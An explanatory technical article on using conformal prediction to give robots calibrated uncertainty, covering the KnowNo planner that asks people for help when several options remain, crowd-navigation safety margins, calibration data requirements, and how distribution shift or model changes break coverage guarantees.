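# Conformal prediction for robots that plan, ask for help and move safely

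## What conformal prediction gives a robot

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model's past errors to build a set of answers, or a margin around one answer, that contains the truth with a probability the user chooses in advance. It works with any model, even a black box, and doesn't require knowing the data's distribution. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) traces the idea to papers from 1999, and the faster version that most roboticists now use to papers from 2002.

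Conformal prediction can help a robot decide whether to act or ask for help. Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal bowl could ruin the microwave or start a fire. The robot's planner (the component that proposes its next action, here a large language model) attaches a confidence to each option, but those confidences can be badly wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this scene to introduce KnowNo, a system that acts when conformal prediction leaves only one option and otherwise asks a person.

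The other robot has to get past a pedestrian. A model predicts where the pedestrian will be a second from now, and the robot has to decide how much room to leave around that point. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, set that room by adding a conformal margin to the radii of the robot and the person. For both robots, someone has to find out how wrong the model has been in similar situations and how much allowance that error requires.

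### From past errors to a threshold

The commonly used version is called split conformal prediction because the designer splits the data in two. One part trains the model. The other part, the calibration set, consists of N held-out examples with known answers and is used only to measure error. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly an answer fits the model's prediction, with higher meaning worse. For the pedestrian it can be the distance in metres between the forecast position and the real one. For the bowl it can be one minus the planner's confidence in an option.
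2. Compute the score of the true answer in each of the N calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Here ε is the failure probability that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. If k comes out larger than N, q is infinite.
4. In a new case, keep every candidate answer whose score is no higher than q.

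Given a list of options, conformal prediction keeps a subset called a prediction set. For a continuous quantity, it gives a prediction region, such as a disc of radius q around the forecast position. Coverage is the probability that the set or region contains the truth, and the procedure makes it at least 1 − ε.

In an invented example, a robot has recorded forecast errors for 19 pedestrians. Sorted, they are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46, 0.52, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.30 metres. With ε = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 0.74, so the robot draws a disc of radius 0.74 metres around each new forecast. The disc would be the same size if the largest error were 13 metres instead of 1.30, because the method controls how often pedestrians fall outside the disc but not how far outside they fall.

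The same method applies to the choice of bowl. Suppose that over 19 kitchen scenes the 18th smallest score is 0.80. The robot then keeps every option in which the planner's confidence is at least 0.20. If the plastic bowl gets 0.56, the metal bowl 0.31 and nothing else more than 0.10, the robot keeps both bowls as options and asks for help. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85, the robot keeps only that option and goes ahead.

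The "+ 1" in the rank looks like pedantry, and with 19 cases it changes nothing. With 20 cases it does. Ninety per cent of 20 is 18, but the 18th smallest of 20 scores gives coverage of only 18/21, or about 86 per cent, and the correct rank is 19. (Huang and colleagues state the rule with the "+ 1" and then leave it out of the formula for their planner's margin. The slip costs less than 1/(N + 1) of coverage, which hardly matters with a large calibration set.)

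The same arithmetic sets a minimum number of labelled examples, N. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the requirement as N ≥ (1 − ε)/ε. With fewer examples, q is infinite and the region includes every possible outcome. Coverage of 90 per cent needs only nine examples, but 99 per cent needs 99 and 99.9 per cent needs 999.

### Why a rank is enough

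For the proof, we add the score of the new case's true answer to the N calibration scores, which makes N + 1 numbers, and assume for simplicity that no two are equal. The new score is at most q exactly when it is among the k smallest of these numbers. If the new case is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1, so the chance that it has rank k or lower is k/(N + 1). Since k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up, that chance is at least 1 − ε. In the pedestrian example it is 18/20, exactly 90 per cent. Ties can only raise it. Lindemann and colleagues note that for scores with a continuous distribution, the coverage is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1), so the method is not needlessly cautious.

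This argument holds even if the model is poor. It does require the ranks to be equally likely, and the assumption behind that step is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. So do scenes drawn at random without replacement from a set of recordings, even though those draws are not independent, since each one changes which scenes remain.

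Exchangeability is easy to lose. If a robot is calibrated in a tidy laboratory kitchen and then used in a cluttered home, the new scores will tend to rank high among the calibration scores. Coverage then falls below 1 − ε, and the calculation does not reveal the drop. This difference between the calibration setting and the setting of use is called distribution shift. Some methods correct for it, for example by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new setting, but each needs some information or assumption about how the two settings differ.

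The ranking step is also why training examples cannot be reused for calibration. A model usually fits its training data better than fresh data, so its errors on that data are too small and q comes out too low. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids this problem by retraining the model once for every candidate answer, with the new case included. This makes better use of scarce data, but retraining a large neural network that many times is rarely practical.

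### One calibration set, many runs

The guarantee described so far is marginal, meaning that it averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case. Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a robot whose performance someone records over a number of runs. In their example, the guarantee applies to the control algorithm on average over calibration and test runs, not to any individual run. Ren and colleagues point out that, in practice, a user who wants the stated probability to hold anew for each case needs a new calibration set each time.

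In practice, a team calibrates once and then runs the robot for months. Calibration fixes q, and with it the robot's true coverage, which may be above or below 1 − ε depending on which cases were drawn for calibration. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, we can calculate exactly how this coverage varies between calibration sets. Replacing each score with the fraction of all possible cases that score lower turns the N calibration scores into N uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The robot's true coverage is the k-th smallest of them, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k.

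For the 19 pedestrians, true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is the intended 0.9, but the spread is wide. About 42 per cent of calibration sets give true coverage below 90 per cent, and about 8 per cent give coverage below 80 per cent. A team that happened to record 19 predictable walkers could not tell from the scores alone that its coverage was low.

The remedy is to ask for a dataset-conditional guarantee, one that holds for the calibration set actually drawn except with a small probability δ. Vovk worked out the conditions for it. The designer calibrates at a stricter failure level ε̂, smaller than the ε in the promise, and then

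P(truth in set | calibration set) ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1) ε̂⌋,

except with probability δ over the draw of the calibration set. Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the δ-quantile, the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability δ. The designer picks the largest ε̂ for which the right-hand side is still at least 1 − ε.

Ren and colleagues use N = 400 and δ = 0.01. With those numbers and a coverage target of 85 per cent, calibrating at ε = 0.15 sets the threshold at the 341st smallest score. That satisfies the marginal guarantee, but nearly half of all calibration sets would give less than 85 per cent coverage, and one in a hundred would give less than about 81 per cent. Meeting the target for all but one in a hundred calibration sets requires a stricter level. With v = 44, the one-per-cent quantile of the coverage distribution, Beta(357, 44), is just above 0.85, and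 with v = 45 the quantile is just below it. The right failure level is therefore 44/401, or about 0.11, which raises the threshold to the 357th smallest score.

Counting failures confirms that rank 357 is the lowest rank that δ = 0.01 allows. If a threshold really fails 15 per cent of the time, about 60 of the 400 calibration scores should lie above it. The chance that 43 or fewer do is about 0.8 per cent, and the chance that 44 or fewer do is about 1.3 per cent. Rank 357 leaves 43 scores above the threshold, and rank 356 would leave 44.

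A simpler recipe, also from Vovk, subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) from ε. It needs no tables, but here it gives a failure level of 0.074 instead of 0.110, which makes the 372nd score the threshold. Vovk calls the recipe somewhat crude, and its higher threshold lets through more options, so the robot asks more questions than the promise requires. Collecting more data is the better way to bring the failure level closer to ε. With 4,000 calibration cases, the exact method permits a level of about 0.137. With only 19, no threshold can support a 90 per cent promise at δ = 0.01, because even the largest score secures only about 78 per cent. The largest score is enough once there are 44 cases.

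The dataset-conditional guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the cases have to be independent draws from one distribution. As an extreme example, suppose 19 of a fixed set of 20 recorded scenes are picked at random for calibration and the last is the test. The order is exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee of 90 per cent holds. But the 19 calibration scenes determine which scene is left, so the coverage given that calibration set is either 0 or 1.

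A designer can use the union bound to get a single figure for everything that can go wrong. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent, so the chance of an unlucky calibration set or a missed answer is at most δ + ε.

### What coverage leaves open

Ninety per cent coverage is an average over cases, so the errors can be concentrated in one kind of case. If one instruction in ten involves a metal bowl, a robot can meet its target even if it leaves the right answer out of the set every time there is a metal bowl. In Vovk's milder example, a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent errs for 10 per cent of men and no women, giving both groups reason to object.

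Vovk proves that, without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee coverage for each particular input, such as the exact image from a robot's camera. Suppose a method guaranteed coverage of 1 − ε for every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Consider any input that has probability zero of recurring exactly, such as a continuous sensor reading. If the answer is a number, the method's prediction region for that input would be infinitely large with probability at least 1 − ε. If the answer is one of several options, each option, right or wrong, would be in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − ε. With five options and ε = 0.15, the set would contain at least 4.25 of them on average, and the robot would ask for help almost every time.

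A designer who can name the important groups of scenes in advance, such as those with metal objects and those without, can calibrate separately on each group and get the marginal guarantee within each. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, and the rarest group, which is often the one people worry about, has the fewest.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether a set is useful. A rule that ignores the camera and returns every option nine times out of ten, and no options the tenth time, has exactly 90 per cent coverage. Conformal prediction doesn't usually behave this way, but an inaccurate forecaster can still produce a disc that fills the corridor, so the robot stays where it is. Any score gives valid coverage, but a bad one gives sets too large to act on, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in the procedure.

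For the pedestrian, the margin can be improved by dividing each error by the model's estimate of its own uncertainty in that situation. The margin then shrinks for someone walking steadily down a corridor and grows for someone hesitating at a junction, and the overall coverage guarantee is unchanged. For the planner, Ren and colleagues note that the sets are smallest on average when the confidences match the true probabilities of the options. In their 2023 tests, on language models long since superseded, the planner needed help more often when the match was poor. When they replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options by their letter, the planner still reached 87 per cent success against a target of 85, but the share of cases in which it needed a person rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

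## Build a planner that asks when it is unsure

KnowNo turns the choice of a robot's next action into a multiple-choice question, which a language model writes and then answers. Ren and colleagues measured help rates in 2023 using models that have since been superseded, but the procedure works with any model that gives probabilities for its next word.

### From an instruction to a question

1. The robot's software describes the scene in text, usually with the help of an object detector, and adds the person's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes.
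2. From this text the language model writes four possible next steps. The worked examples steer it towards steps that differ in meaning and not just in wording.
3. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and letters them A to E.
4. A second prompt shows the model the lettered list and asks for the letter of the correct option. The software reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the five letters as its next token (a token is a word or part of a word). These probabilities are the planner's confidences.
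5. The software keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q, where q is the threshold from the calibration set.
6. If one option is left, a low-level controller turns it into movement. Otherwise the robot puts the remaining options to a person as an ordinary question.

In Ren and colleagues' example of the two bowls, the model gives a confidence of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 to putting the metal bowl there, 0.08 to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 0.03 to putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin. An option needs a confidence of at least 0.21 to be kept, which means that q is 0.79. Only the two microwave options meet this threshold, so the robot asks "Which one, plastic or metal?" and the person says plastic. A robot that simply took the top option would also have chosen the plastic bowl, but by a margin of only 0.03.

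In another published example, a counter holds an apple and a dirty sponge, and the person says "It is rotten" and asks the robot to dispose of it. The model gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin, 0.20 to putting the sponge in the landfill bin, 0.12 to putting the apple in the landfill bin, 0.08 to putting the sponge in the compost bin and 0.04 to "an option not listed here". With the threshold at 0.21, only the first option stays, and the robot goes ahead without asking. If calibration had set the threshold at 0.20, the second option would have stayed too, and the robot would have asked the person.

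### The option that is not on the list

The fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers scenes in which none of the model's four proposals is right. Suppose this happens in one scene out of five. Without the fifth option, no threshold could raise coverage above 80 per cent, because the set could include only the four proposals. The fifth option gives every scene a correct letter, and the designer uses it to label such scenes in the calibration data. If it is in the set when the robot meets a similar scene, the person tells the robot what to do instead.

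When "an option not listed here" is the right answer but the model gives it very little probability, the scene gets a high nonconformity score. Enough of these scenes will push q up and the bar down, which lets weaker options into the set in every scene, including the easy ones. A planner that proposes poor actions can therefore still reach its target, but it needs a person's help more often.

The programmer also has to handle the case where "an option not listed here" is the only option left. Under the rule, a robot with a single option should act, but this option names no action, so the robot has to ask.

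### Why letters and not sentences

It would seem simpler to skip the letters and score each proposed action by the probability of its whole sentence. A language model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a sentence y with tokens σ₁ to σₖ is a product:

p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give long sentences lower scores than short ones, whatever they mean, because no probability is larger than one. If every token had probability 0.8, a six-token action would score 0.26 and a twelve-token action 0.07. "Pick up the Coke" would then score higher than "open the top drawer and put the Coke in it" partly because it is shorter.

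Paraphrases cause a second problem. A model can describe putting a sponge in a drawer in many ways, and the probability is split among the wordings. A sensible action with many phrasings can therefore look less likely than a silly one with a single phrasing. Sampling many sentences and grouping them by meaning can help, but it takes a lot of computation. KnowNo gets a similar effect with less computation by having the model write a few options with different meanings and then comparing the probabilities of their single-letter labels, which all have the same length. Ren and colleagues add that the format suits language models because their training data includes many multiple-choice questions.

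The letters bring a bias of their own, as GPT-3.5 showed. Shuffling the options helps with this but doesn't cure it.

### From coverage to success

Coverage guarantees something about the robot's prediction sets, but the user wants a guarantee about its actions. To get from one to the other, we assume that exactly one of the five options is right in each scene, and that the person always picks the right option if the robot offers it and stops the robot otherwise. A new scene can then go in three ways.

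- The set contains the right option and nothing else. The robot carries it out.
- The set contains the right option and some others. The robot asks, and the person picks the right one.
- The set doesn't contain the right option. Either the robot acts on a single wrong option or the person stops it, and both count as failures.

The planner succeeds in the first two cases and fails in the third, so

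P(correct plan) = P(right option in set) ≥ 1 − ε.

KnowNo calibrates for the dataset-conditional guarantee, so the inequality holds with probability 1 − δ. The argument depends heavily on the person answering correctly, and real helpers make mistakes.

The two kinds of failure in the third case have very different consequences. If a person stops the robot, some time is lost, but if the robot acts on a single wrong option, it may put metal in the microwave. The two kinds together occur in at most a fraction ε of scenes, so the robot acts wrongly on its own at most that often, but we can't tell from the guarantee how many failures are of each kind. The set can also be empty. If the bar is 0.21 and the model gives every option a confidence of 0.20, no option stays in the set and the robot has none to offer. This also counts as a failure in the proof, although a helpful person would simply tell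 the robot what to do.

Many household requests have more than one right answer. If someone asks for a cola and the counter has a Coke and a Pepsi, either will do. For these scenes, Ren and colleagues treat the acceptable option in which the model has the most confidence as the true answer, then calibrate as before. The prediction set contains that option with probability at least 1 − ε, and the same three cases follow. The robot can then skip some unnecessary questions. In one recorded scene, the instruction was "Bring me something to drink", and the counter held a RedBull, a bottled tea and a Pepsi. KnowNo kept only the tea, which was an acceptable choice.

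All this covers a single decision. A task with several steps needs a different calibration, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

### The simulated table

The first tests used a simulated robot arm at a table with three blocks and three bowls in green, yellow and blue. Ren and colleagues made the instructions vague in three ways. In the attribute setting, the person might call a bowl a "receptacle". In the numeric setting, the person asked for "a few" blocks, meaning either two or three. In the spatial setting, the person wanted one block "next to" another but had a particular side in mind. They drew 400 calibration scenes at random, set a target of 85 per cent and ran 200 trials for each method in each setting.

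The experiments compared KnowNo with five other methods. Simple Set uses the same confidences without calibration. It adds options, starting with the most likely, until their confidences sum to more than the target. Ensemble Set builds its set the same way, but gives the model 20 differently worded prompts and uses the share in which it picks an option as that option's confidence. This takes 20 times the computation. Prompt Set has the model list the plausible options, and Binary has it write "certain" or "uncertain". No Help always takes the top option.

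KnowNo's success rates came closest to the target overall, and the other methods missed it by more as the instructions became vaguer. Prompt Set completed only 35 per cent of the spatial tasks. Binary did well at some levels of success, but it doesn't let the user choose the level. Ren and colleagues thought fine-tuning might improve the model's own statements of certainty, but when they tried it on GPT-3, the model overfitted even with thousands of examples.

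I would not read much into small distances from the target, though.

With 200 trials, chance alone moves a success rate by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Because KnowNo allows for an unlucky calibration set, its true coverage should average about 89 per cent with 400 calibration scenes and a target of 85 per cent. A correctly built system should therefore give a result a few points above the target.

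The comparison with Simple Set is more informative, because both methods start from the same confidences. KnowNo needed up to 24 per cent less help to reach the same success level, and the gap was widest for the vaguest instructions. In the rotten apple scene, for example, with a target of 85 per cent, Simple Set adds options until their combined confidence passes 0.85. That takes three options (0.56, 0.20 and 0.12), so it asks for help, while only one option clears KnowNo's bar of 0.21.

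In the simulation, Ren and colleagues also kept the same options but replaced the letter confidences, first with the probability of each whole sentence and then with perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. They calibrated every version at ε = 0.15.

| Setting | Variance of option length | Help rate, letters | Help rate, sentences | Help rate, sentences corrected for length |
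|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the numeric setting, where the options varied most in length, sentence scores made the robot ask every time, and the average set contained about four of the five options. But length can't be the whole explanation, because correcting for it didn't help. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidences more accurate.

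### The kitchen

The main real-world single-step test put a mobile robot in an office kitchen, in front of a counter, two drawers and a set of bins. Each scene had three objects on the counter. Some instructions were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), while others didn't specify which drawer to use, relied on a pronoun, such as "it" for a rotten item, or invited an unsafe action. The planner was Google's PaLM-2L and the target was again 85 per cent. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues lowered Simple Set's nominal target to 76 per cent, the level at which it matched KnowNo's plan success in simulation.

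Plan success means the robot chose a correct action, with or without help. Task success means it also carried out that action.

| Method | Nominal target | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| No Help | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | none | 0 |

KnowNo needed human help in 67 per cent of cases and Simple Set in 81 per cent, with the same plan success. Ren and colleagues call this a 14 per cent reduction, but it is a reduction of 14 percentage points, or about a sixth of Simple Set's requests for help. They don't report the number of kitchen trials, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

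A single remaining option doesn't always mean that the instruction was clear. In one scene with two sodas and two drawers, the person asked for the soda to go in the drawer. KnowNo kept only the option to put the Coke in the top drawer. That happened to be what the person wanted, but Ren and colleagues attributed the robot's confidence to the model's bias towards top drawers.

### A right plan and an unfinished task

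KnowNo's plans succeeded 87 per cent of the time, which met its 85 per cent target, but it completed only 76 per cent of tasks, nine points below the target. Most of the gap comes from the controller, which carried out actions successfully about 86 per cent of the time. Multiplying the plan and controller success rates gives 75 per cent, close to the task success rate in the table. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any action it chooses, but the robot often failed to do so in the kitchen.

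Asking more questions is a poor way to compensate for failures in execution. If those failures are independent of planning, the plan would have to be right almost 99 per cent of the time for the robot to finish 85 per cent of tasks with this controller. With 400 calibration scenes and δ = 0.01, the threshold would have to be the largest calibration score, and the robot would probably ask about nearly everything. If the controller worked only 80 per cent of the time, the robot could not reach 85 per cent however many questions it asked.

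The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the text mentions only the plastic one, so the model gives it nearly all the confidence and the robot acts without asking. If calibration uses perfect descriptions but the deployed robot relies on a detector, the guarantee does not cover the detector's mistakes.

Ren and colleagues report the steps they took to make these assumptions hold. For the microwave task, they took the positions of the objects as known and scripted the arm's movements. In a separate experiment, an arm sorted toy food. The detector had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty, so they kept the two out of the same scene. They also put clear tape on items such as the donut and the waffle to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. The arm then failed to carry out an action only once in 50 trials. These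 steps are reasonable in a study of planning, but a robot in someone else's kitchen would have to work without them.

### Small sets and few questions

A robot asks for help unless its set contains exactly one option, so a small average set size does not guarantee few questions. For example, suppose one robot always has two options left, while another has one option half the time and three the other half. Both have an average set size of two, but the first asks every time and the second asks half the time.

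In tests by Ren and colleagues, smaller sets did not always mean fewer questions. When they replaced PaLM-2L with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, the average set in the kitchen scenes shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67 per cent. The fine-tuned version had mostly cut down the sets of three and four options. If empty sets were rare, the average question went from about 2.8 options to 2.3, so questions became easier to answer but were just as frequent. On the simulated table, the spatial setting had slightly larger sets on average than the numeric one (2.23 options against 2.17) but a lower help rate (69 per cent against 79). Ren and colleagues leave a method that maximises the number of single-option sets to future work.

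The success guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks for help. A robot that keeps all five options every time has perfect coverage and, with a perfect helper, always ends up with the right plan, even if its language model produces nonsense. In one test, Ren and colleagues deliberately gave a two-armed robot only ambiguous instructions, such as asking it to pass an object without saying where the person stood, and it came close to asking every time. It reached 84 per cent plan success against a target of 85 and asked for help in 92 per cent of cases. In ten trials on the physical arms, it succeeded nine times and asked nine times.

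The user controls this trade-off through ε. A surgical robot, for example, should have a much lower tolerance for error than a robot cleaning a living room (Princeton Engineering, 2024). In the simulations, success and the amount of help both rose as ε fell from 0.25 to 0.01.

A useful check is to compare the robot with one that asks at random. The kitchen planner is right 62 per cent of the time without help. If it asked in a random 67 per cent of scenes and showed the person all five options, a perfect helper would get all of those scenes right and the planner would get 62 per cent of the rest, for a total of about 87 per cent. KnowNo has the same plan success and help rate.

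The comparison is somewhat unfair to KnowNo, because its questions were shorter and its helper had to stop the robot when the right option was missing. Letting the helper name the right action in those cases would raise KnowNo's success without adding questions. Still, the comparison means we can't conclude from the kitchen figures alone that KnowNo picked the right moments to ask, although it met its target for plans.

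## Collect calibration tasks that match deployment

KnowNo's threshold comes from 400 scenarios, and its guarantee covers new scenarios only if they come from the same source. Ren and colleagues define a scenario as an environment, an instruction and a goal. In the bowl example, the environment is the counter with its two bowls and the microwave, the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", and the goal is what the person wants, the plastic bowl in the microwave. The instruction often reveals only part of the goal, so someone has to find out what each person meant before a log of camera images and spoken requests can serve as a calibration set.

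The designer has to draw independent samples from the distribution of scenarios the robot will face. In a home, the samples should match how often residents make each request, how they phrase it, what they want when they are vague, and which objects are in the cupboards. In a warehouse, scenes from a quiet week in March don't represent December. It is safest to pick requests at random from everything people ask of the robot, because engineers who choose scenes by hand tend to pick interesting ones, which changes the proportions.

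Ren and colleagues imagine a future robot collecting its calibration set in the user's home, with the user stating their true intentions during calibration. At ten requests a day, 400 scenes would take 40 days.

### Scenes made from templates

Ren and colleagues defined the distributions for their experiments themselves. For the simulated table, the software filled in a sentence template with a verb, a number or colour, "blocks" or "bowls", a position and a target. Every combination was equally likely. The software then made the sentence vague by swapping in words from a list, such as "grass-colored" for "green".

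The kitchen distribution used 18 objects and seven types of instruction in equal shares. Two types were clear requests, one plain and one indirect ("I want a healthy fruit to munch on"). Two more had several acceptable answers. The other three covered the vague locations, unsafe actions and pronouns from the kitchen test. GPT-4 helped write the indirect requests. When an instruction didn't say which drawer to use, the software chose the intended drawer at random, with equal odds.

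This makes the experiment clean, because the calibration and test scenes share a distribution. But the guarantee is for scenes generated from the template, and a real kitchen will differ from them. Unsafe requests probably don't make up a seventh of what people ask for. A model biased towards the top drawer is right half the time when the intended drawer is chosen at random, but it would be wrong every time for someone who habitually means the lower one. The food-sorting scenes never put peanut butter next to a meat patty, so their guarantee doesn't cover a table that has both.

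Generating 4,000 scenes from the same template instead of 400 reduces the random error in the threshold, but it doesn't make the scenes any more like the kitchen where the robot will work.

Ren and colleagues took about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step examples and 4 hours to label 400 multi-step ones, or about 14 and 36 seconds each. Labelling was quick partly because the software had already chosen the goal, so the labeller only had to find the matching option. In a home, someone has to ask the user what the goal is. Storing the goal as well as the letter of the right option is worthwhile, because a new model or prompt will produce a new list of options and the old letters will no longer apply. Later methods need the same kind of data. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the planner, calibrates on independently drawn mission scenarios, each paired with a correct robot plan.

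### An average over easy and hard tasks

Suppose 90 per cent of a robot's tasks are easy and it succeeds at 99 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are hard and it succeeds at 40 per cent. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.931. The robot meets a 90 per cent target even though it fails most of the hard tasks, which account for 87 per cent of its failures.

The average success rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the same robot moves to a site where 30 per cent of tasks are hard, its success rate falls to about 81 per cent, although no task has become harder. The rate drops below the 90 per cent target once slightly more than 15 per cent of tasks are hard.

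Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem within long tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, they analysed runs of up to 50 steps by agents built on four language models, and found that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence that appears only in the later stages. Developers can break down a robot's calibration data by stage in the same way, although the agents in this study were not robots.

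Calibrating each type of task separately prevents easy tasks from making up for hard ones, but it takes more data. The table below shows what this requires for the kitchen's seven instruction types, with a target of 85 per cent for each type and a chance δ = 0.01 of an unlucky calibration set. I calculated the thresholds from the Beta distribution described earlier and the labelling times from the pace at which Ren and colleagues labelled their data.

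| Scenes per type | Threshold | Average true coverage | Labelling time for seven types, single-step | Labelling time for seven types, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | largest score | 96.7% | 0.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 57 | 3rd largest | 94.8% | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |
| 100 | 7th largest | 93.1% | 2.6 hours | 7 hours |
| 400 | 44th largest | 89.0% | 10.5 hours | 28 hours |

With fewer than 29 scenes of a type, no finite threshold can meet the guarantee. Splitting the original 400 scenes evenly among seven types leaves about 57 of each, which is enough, but the robot then has to aim for about 95 per cent coverage instead of 89, so it will ask more questions. If the guarantee has to hold for all seven types at once with the same δ, each type gets only a seventh of that δ, which raises the thresholds further.

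Finding examples of a rare type can take longer than labelling them. If one request in 50 involves metal, a designer must log about 1,450 random requests to get 29 that do. Separate calibration lets the designer stage extra metal scenes without upsetting the overall proportions, because each threshold uses only one type of scene. The staged scenes still have to resemble the metal scenes that the robot will meet.

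### How the match breaks in use

Deployment most obviously stops matching the calibration tasks when the user or room is new. The model tends to give the right option less confidence when objects or phrasings are unfamiliar, so the prediction set leaves that option out more often. The robot may ask for help more often, but it may also ask less often if the model is confidently wrong about the new objects, so the help rate isn't a reliable signal. The reliable check is to find out what the user wanted in a random sample of episodes, including ones in which the robot didn't ask. A hundred episodes give the success rate to within about seven percentage points either way.

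Scenes from the same household are not independent draws from the population of households. Suppose a team records 20 scenes in each of 20 homes and treats them as 400 independent cases. If every scene in a home got the same score, the team would have only 20 independent cases. At δ = 0.01, even using the largest score as the threshold would guarantee only about 79 per cent coverage, so the team could not promise 85 per cent. For real homes, the effective sample size lies between 20 and 400. To gauge the effect, the team can leave out one home at a time, calibrate on the rest and test on the one left out. If coverage varies much more between homes than chance would explain, the effective sample size is well below 400. Taking one random scene from each of many homes avoids the problem. For a robot that will only ever serve one home, the relevant sample is that home's requests over time.

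Changing the software can make calibration data stop matching deployment, even when the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets while varying quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more or less even. Tests run under the same settings as calibration substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under different settings.

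Suppose a model gives a wrong option a confidence of 0.55, the right one 0.25, and the other three 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. With KnowNo's bar at 0.21, the top two options stay in the set, so the robot asks for help. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The wrong option now has 0.80 and the right one 0.16, which is below the bar, so the robot acts on the wrong option without asking. The order of the options hasn't changed, but the bar was set for the old confidences.

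A new model version or a reworded prompt can change the confidences in the same way. The team can check for this before release by running the stored calibration scenes through the new software and computing a new threshold. If the new version writes different options, someone has to relabel the scenes before the team computes the threshold.

The last way to break the coverage guarantee is to tune on the calibration set. A team might try 20 prompts on the same 400 scenes and keep the one that leads to the fewest questions. Each prompt has a 1 per cent chance of getting a threshold that is too low, so by the union bound the chance that at least one of the 20 does could be as high as 20 per cent. The team is also more likely to pick such a prompt, because a lower threshold makes the robot ask less. Coverage then drops on fresh scenes. The team can avoid this by tuning and calibrating on different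 scenes, or by dividing δ by the number of prompts.

### A test on unfamiliar requests

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo and their own planner, which retrieves worked examples of reasoning about similar tasks before it chooses. They calibrated on 400 kitchen scenes, and their original test set had 200 scenes with the same mix. They then added test sets of 200 unambiguous instructions, 200 ambiguous instructions, and 100 scenes with new objects and instructions. The language models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, both long since superseded.

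The table gives success rates in per cent, with help rates in brackets. Success here means the planner's set contained what the user wanted. KnowNo's target success rate was 85 per cent.

| Test set | KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | KnowNo, GPT-4 | Introspective, GPT-3.5 | Introspective, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 83.0 (74.5) | 83.0 (72.0) | 92.0 (69.0) | 99.5 (68.5) |
| All unambiguous | 90.5 (67.0) | 95.0 (36.5) | 91.0 (14.5) | 98.5 (1.0) |
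| All ambiguous | 84.5 (86.5) | 93.5 (85.5) | 94.0 (97.5) | 98.5 (90.5) |
| New objects and instructions | 80.0 (86.0) | 85.0 (61.0) | 88.0 (70.0) | 92.0 (65.0) |

With GPT-3.5, KnowNo fell five points short of its 85 per cent target on the new scenes. This is weak evidence that the shift hurt performance, because a planner with a true success rate of 85 per cent would score 80 or lower on 100 scenes about one time in ten. It had also scored only 83 per cent on the original mix, and with GPT-4 KnowNo did slightly better on the new scenes than on the original mix.

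The original mix contains both clear and ambiguous instructions. If the two larger sets were its two parts, its success rate should lie between theirs. With GPT-4, its success rate is more than ten points below both, a gap too large to be due to chance. The larger sets must therefore differ from the original in more than the share of ambiguous instructions.

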